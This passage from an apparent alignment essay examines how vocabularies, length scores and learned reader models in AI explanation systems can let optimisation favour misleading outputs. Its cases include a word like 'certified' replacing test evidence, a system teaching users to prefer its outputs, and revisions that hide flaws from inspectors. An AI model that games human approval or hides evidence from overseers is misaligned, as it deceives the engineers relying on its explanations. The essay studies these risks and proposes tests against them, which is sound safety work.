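This holds because an interpreter written in the first language can run any program written in the second. Combining that interpreter with the shortest description of x in the second language gives a description of x in the first, and the only added length is that of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so c is at most the length of the longer interpreter.

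A score has to rank outputs, and the constant can reverse a ranking, even though a fixed number of extra bits hardly matters for very long outputs. If one output is g bits shorter than another in the first language, the theorem guarantees that it stays shorter in the second only if g is more than 2c, because one output could grow by c while the other shrinks by c. An interpreter can easily take thousands of bits. The plain and misleading explanations of the amplifier take 48 and 36 bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee which is shorter in another language.

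Replacing one word in the vocabulary can reverse which of two explanations is shorter. The plain explanation, A, uses four symbols to describe the half-open transistor, while the misleading one, B, uses the single symbol "switch". If the designers replace "switch" in their list of 16 primitives with a symbol for a half-open transistor, and spelling out "switch" then takes three symbols, A needs only one symbol for the transistor and B needs three.

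| Explanation | List with "switch" | List with "half-open transistor" |
|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | 12 symbols, 48 bits | 9 symbols, 36 bits |
| B (misleading) | 9 symbols, 36 bits | 11 symbols, 44 bits |

The designers could make this repair just by knowing that amplifiers often contain half-open transistors, without knowing anything about engineers' weaknesses.

The effect of the language can be much larger. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves problems by writing programs and builds its own vocabulary as it goes. One of its programs, which sorts a list of numbers, takes five function calls in that vocabulary but 32 in the primitives the system started with.

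### How much can a word list hold?

If people choose primitives so that short outputs are readable, the list is a small, frozen description of its readers. It can't hold very much. There are about 4 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 primitives from 1,000 candidates, so the choice carries at most

log₂ (1000 choose 16) ≈ 115 bits,

which is about as much as 14 characters of ordinary computer text. Most of those bits probably describe circuits, since a list for engineers needs words like "resistor" whoever reads it. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues trained their persuasion model on 56,283 conversations. Even if it learned only one bit from each, it took in nearly 500 times as much.

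The bound covers only the information the choice adds. It excludes whatever the 1,000 candidates reveal about the people who coined them, and anything the system already knows about how readers respond to particular words. A few bits aren't necessarily safe either, since the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example needed only one bit per defendant.

It matters whether designers choose words that readers understand or words that mislead them. They might include "resistor" because engineers know what it means, or "certified" because engineers stop asking questions when they see it. A length score gives some protection against words like "certified", because adding one makes the text 4 bits longer. The system benefits only if the word replaces something longer. If "certified" replaces a ten-symbol test record, the system saves nine symbols, or 36 bits, and the engineer loses the evidence.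 "Safe" and "negligible" are risky primitives for the same reason, since each lets a system give a verdict without the measurements behind it.

Even a word list chosen purely for comprehension can do harm, because knowing which words readers understand partly means knowing which ones they won't look up. Good intentions don't fix this, but designers can test a list by giving engineers explanations written with its words and asking them questions that have known answers.

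### Formulas learned from readers

Researchers in symbolic regression, which searches automatically for equations that fit data, face a similar choice. They want interpretable equations, and most equate interpretability with having few terms, according to *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025).

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) instead used an online survey, which drew 334 responses, each covering eight multiple-choice questions about equations. One question asked for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. Others asked how an equation behaves as one variable changes. People also rated their confidence in each answer.

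The researchers grouped similar equations and gave each group a score, which was the share of correct answers multiplied by average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a simple formula to predict these scores as percentages:

interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size counts every variable, constant and operation, and non-arithmetic operations include sine and cosine. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ has size 7 and three operations, so it scores 76.2. The expression sin(cos(x)) has size 3 and two operations, both non-arithmetic, and scores 66.2 if counted as one nesting. The learned formula therefore ranks the sum above sin(cos(x)), whereas a score based on length would rank it below.

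Virgolin and colleagues held the formula fixed and used it in a search that also rewarded accuracy. On most of their datasets, the most accurate equations from this search were more accurate than those from a search that minimized length. The equations were often longer but usually had fewer non-arithmetic operations. The researchers judged the most complex ones to be at least as easy to interpret as those from the length search, but they didn't repeat the survey with the optimized equations.

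All the information about readers goes into the formula before the search starts, and there is little of it. Apart from the intercept, which doesn't affect the ranking, the formula has four numbers. If each could take 100 values, together they carry about 27 bits, plus whatever information went into choosing which features to count. The formula also uses only counts, so a search can't use it to find a reassuring phrase.

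How the researchers scored the survey answers is more worrying. Suppose everyone answers correctly about one equation, but with a confidence of only 0.5. For another, half the answers are wrong, but everyone is completely confident. Both equations score 0.5, although only the second misleads anyone. A score that added confidence for correct answers and subtracted it for wrong ones would give the first equation 0.5 and the second 0.

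Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and should decide early. The 2020 formula suggests that a crude model can be fairly safe if it is given very little of each output. A crude model that processes whole explanations would give a search much more to exploit.

The same group later used readers' judgments during the search itself. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) showed 61 engineering students pairs of equations during a search lasting about ten minutes. Each time a student clicked on the equation that seemed more interpretable, a small neural network updated its prediction of that student's preferences, which the search then used.

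A click between two options carries at most one bit, and about half of the searches had 100 clicks or more. So even this learned reader model, which started from the 2020 formula's predictions, typically received roughly as much information about its user as 16 well-chosen primitives could carry, although its network has about 21,000 adjustable numbers and could have stored far more. The number of bits alone doesn't distinguish a word list from a reader model.

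In ML-PIE, by contrast, students' reactions changed the score while the search was running, so a more capable system could raise its score by teaching students to like equations that are easy for it to produce. The same risk applies to any reader model that developers keep retraining. The students' clicks also had no right answers. The students didn't know what the variables stood for, and nobody asked them to work out what an equation meant. Among more complex equations, they preferred ML-PIE's to those from a length search by about 20 percentage points on housing data, but preferred the length search's by about 7 points on credit data. Among simpler equations, they had little preference between the two methods.

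More recent systems often use a language model to judge readability. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) helps explain why. It compared readability scores with human ratings on five datasets, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. The Automated Readability Index, the fixed formula that Wang and colleagues first tried for scientific abstracts, had correlations between 0.07 and 0.56 in absolute value. For a language model given no examples, they were between 0.49 and 0.73. But the language model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so nobody can put a useful limit on what information about readers it contains.

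The risk depends on where developers use a learned judge. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), three language models rate finished equations and their explanations, partly on whether an informed reader could restate the equation in one sentence. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), a language model scores candidate equations during the search, partly on interpretability, and also proposes new operators. A learned judge therefore influences both the score and the vocabulary.

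### Vocabularies that grow by themselves

DreamCoder also changes its vocabulary, but without asking anyone what they like. After solving a batch of problems, it looks for fragments that recur in its programs and turns the most useful ones into new primitives. It tries to minimize

length of the library + length of all the programs rewritten with it.

Suppose a ten-symbol fragment appears in six programs. Replacing it with one new symbol shortens the programs by 54 symbols in total, and defining that symbol adds about ten, so the change is worth making. If the length of definitions didn't count, the system could define each finished program as a new word, and every output would be one symbol long. A developer who lets an AI add words to a fixed list would need to count the length of definitions too.

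DreamCoder's vocabulary changes as the system learns, but readers' reactions play no part in the changes. Some information about people still enters the vocabulary through the starting primitives and the choice of problems. Ellis and colleagues gave the system 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from exam cheat sheets. It learned 93% of them after inventing standard tools such as the inner product of two vectors. Physicists would recognize these tools, probably in part because physicists had chosen the laws.

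Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, point out that DreamCoder's libraries can take expertise to decipher. Their own system, LILO, also builds new primitives by compression, but then asks a language model to name and describe them. For example, the language model renamed "fn_42", a fragment that matches any vowel, to "vowel_regex" (a regex is a text-matching pattern). The names and descriptions also helped the language model that writes LILO's programs, raising the share of text-editing problems it solved from 53% to 63% in a version without a separate exhaustive search.

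Information about readers therefore enters LILO after compression has fixed the definitions, through a model that has learned how people name things. Some of the model's descriptions were wrong. In a drawing task, one suggested that a length doubles when it actually stays the same. A wrong name can do more harm than a bare "fn_42", because readers who see "fn_42" have to look up the definition. Developers could test each name by showing people the name and description without the code, asking what the function would do with certain inputs, and comparing their answers with what it does.

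People might also choose different primitives from the ones that compression picks. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults built geometric patterns from simple shapes and could save any piece they wanted to reuse. Thirty of them worked through patterns in groups of four that shared a hidden part. The pieces they saved most often shortened the whole set of patterns more than the pieces chosen by a DreamCoder-style method or a language model did. The other 30 worked through patterns that each built on an earlier one, and in that condition both people and the DreamCoder-style method came close to the best possible choice.

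Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people save what they expect to need later, while compression saves what would have helped in the past. They designed the groups of four to bring out this difference, so it may be smaller in ordinary work. A vocabulary that grows by compressing old circuit designs could still fill up with terms engineers wouldn't have chosen. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), which proposes compression as a training reward for systems that reorganize code, also concedes that compression may not correlate with reuse.

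### Repeated inspection and revision

Designers usually revise a vocabulary, however it starts out. They train a system, read some outputs, change the list or the score when something looks wrong, and train again. Kumar and Garrabrant call the resulting pressure "outer-loop optimisation". Because designers remove only the flaws they notice, the process favours outputs that pass inspection over many versions.

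Kumar and Garrabrant consider selection through vocabulary revisions weaker than training directly on human approval because it happens less often. Each choice among four variants provides at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so 20 revisions provide at most 40 bits. If training uses a reader model to select the best of eight outputs 100,000 times, each selection provides up to 3 bits, for a total of up to 300,000 bits, 7,500 times as many.

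Revision also does a lot of good. Suppose a system misleads readers in 100 ways, and inspectors can notice 90 of them. If the designers fix all 90, readers face a tenth as many problems. But inspectors can't see the remaining ten, so they can no longer learn much about what is left from a clean inspection. If ten of the 90 fixes merely hide the problem, the system ends up with 20 hidden flaws instead of ten, even though the total has fallen from 100 to 20.

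A single revision can do lasting damage because it affects every later output. Suppose engineers complain that explanations are cluttered with tolerances (how far a part may differ from its stated value). The designers respond by removing "tolerance" from the vocabulary. This choice carries at most 2 bits of information, and nobody means to hide anything. But mentioning a tolerance now takes several symbols, so explanations that omit it score better on length. The complaints stop, and the designers conclude that the explanations have improved.

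The comparison with direct training is no longer reassuring once a program makes the revisions. Five thousand automated revisions, each choosing among four variants, could add 10,000 bits, about 87 times what the original choice of 16 primitives could carry. If the program keeps whichever vocabulary a learned judge rates highest, it is optimizing against a reader model, though more slowly than direct training would. The program might still train each system only on a symbol count, so someone who checked only the training score would miss this. Competition between companies could have a similar effect if each tries its own vocabulary and customers keep the products whose explanations they like.

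Designers can limit the problem by recording how many variants they tried and choosing among them using tests with right answers. Re-RIGHT added a judge of naturalness, which shows how easily approval can enter a score for good reasons. New inspectors share most of the old ones' weaknesses, so bringing them in for a final check helps less than it might seem to. A better final check for the amplifier would be to have engineers predict the circuit's behavior from the explanation, then build the circuit and measure it.
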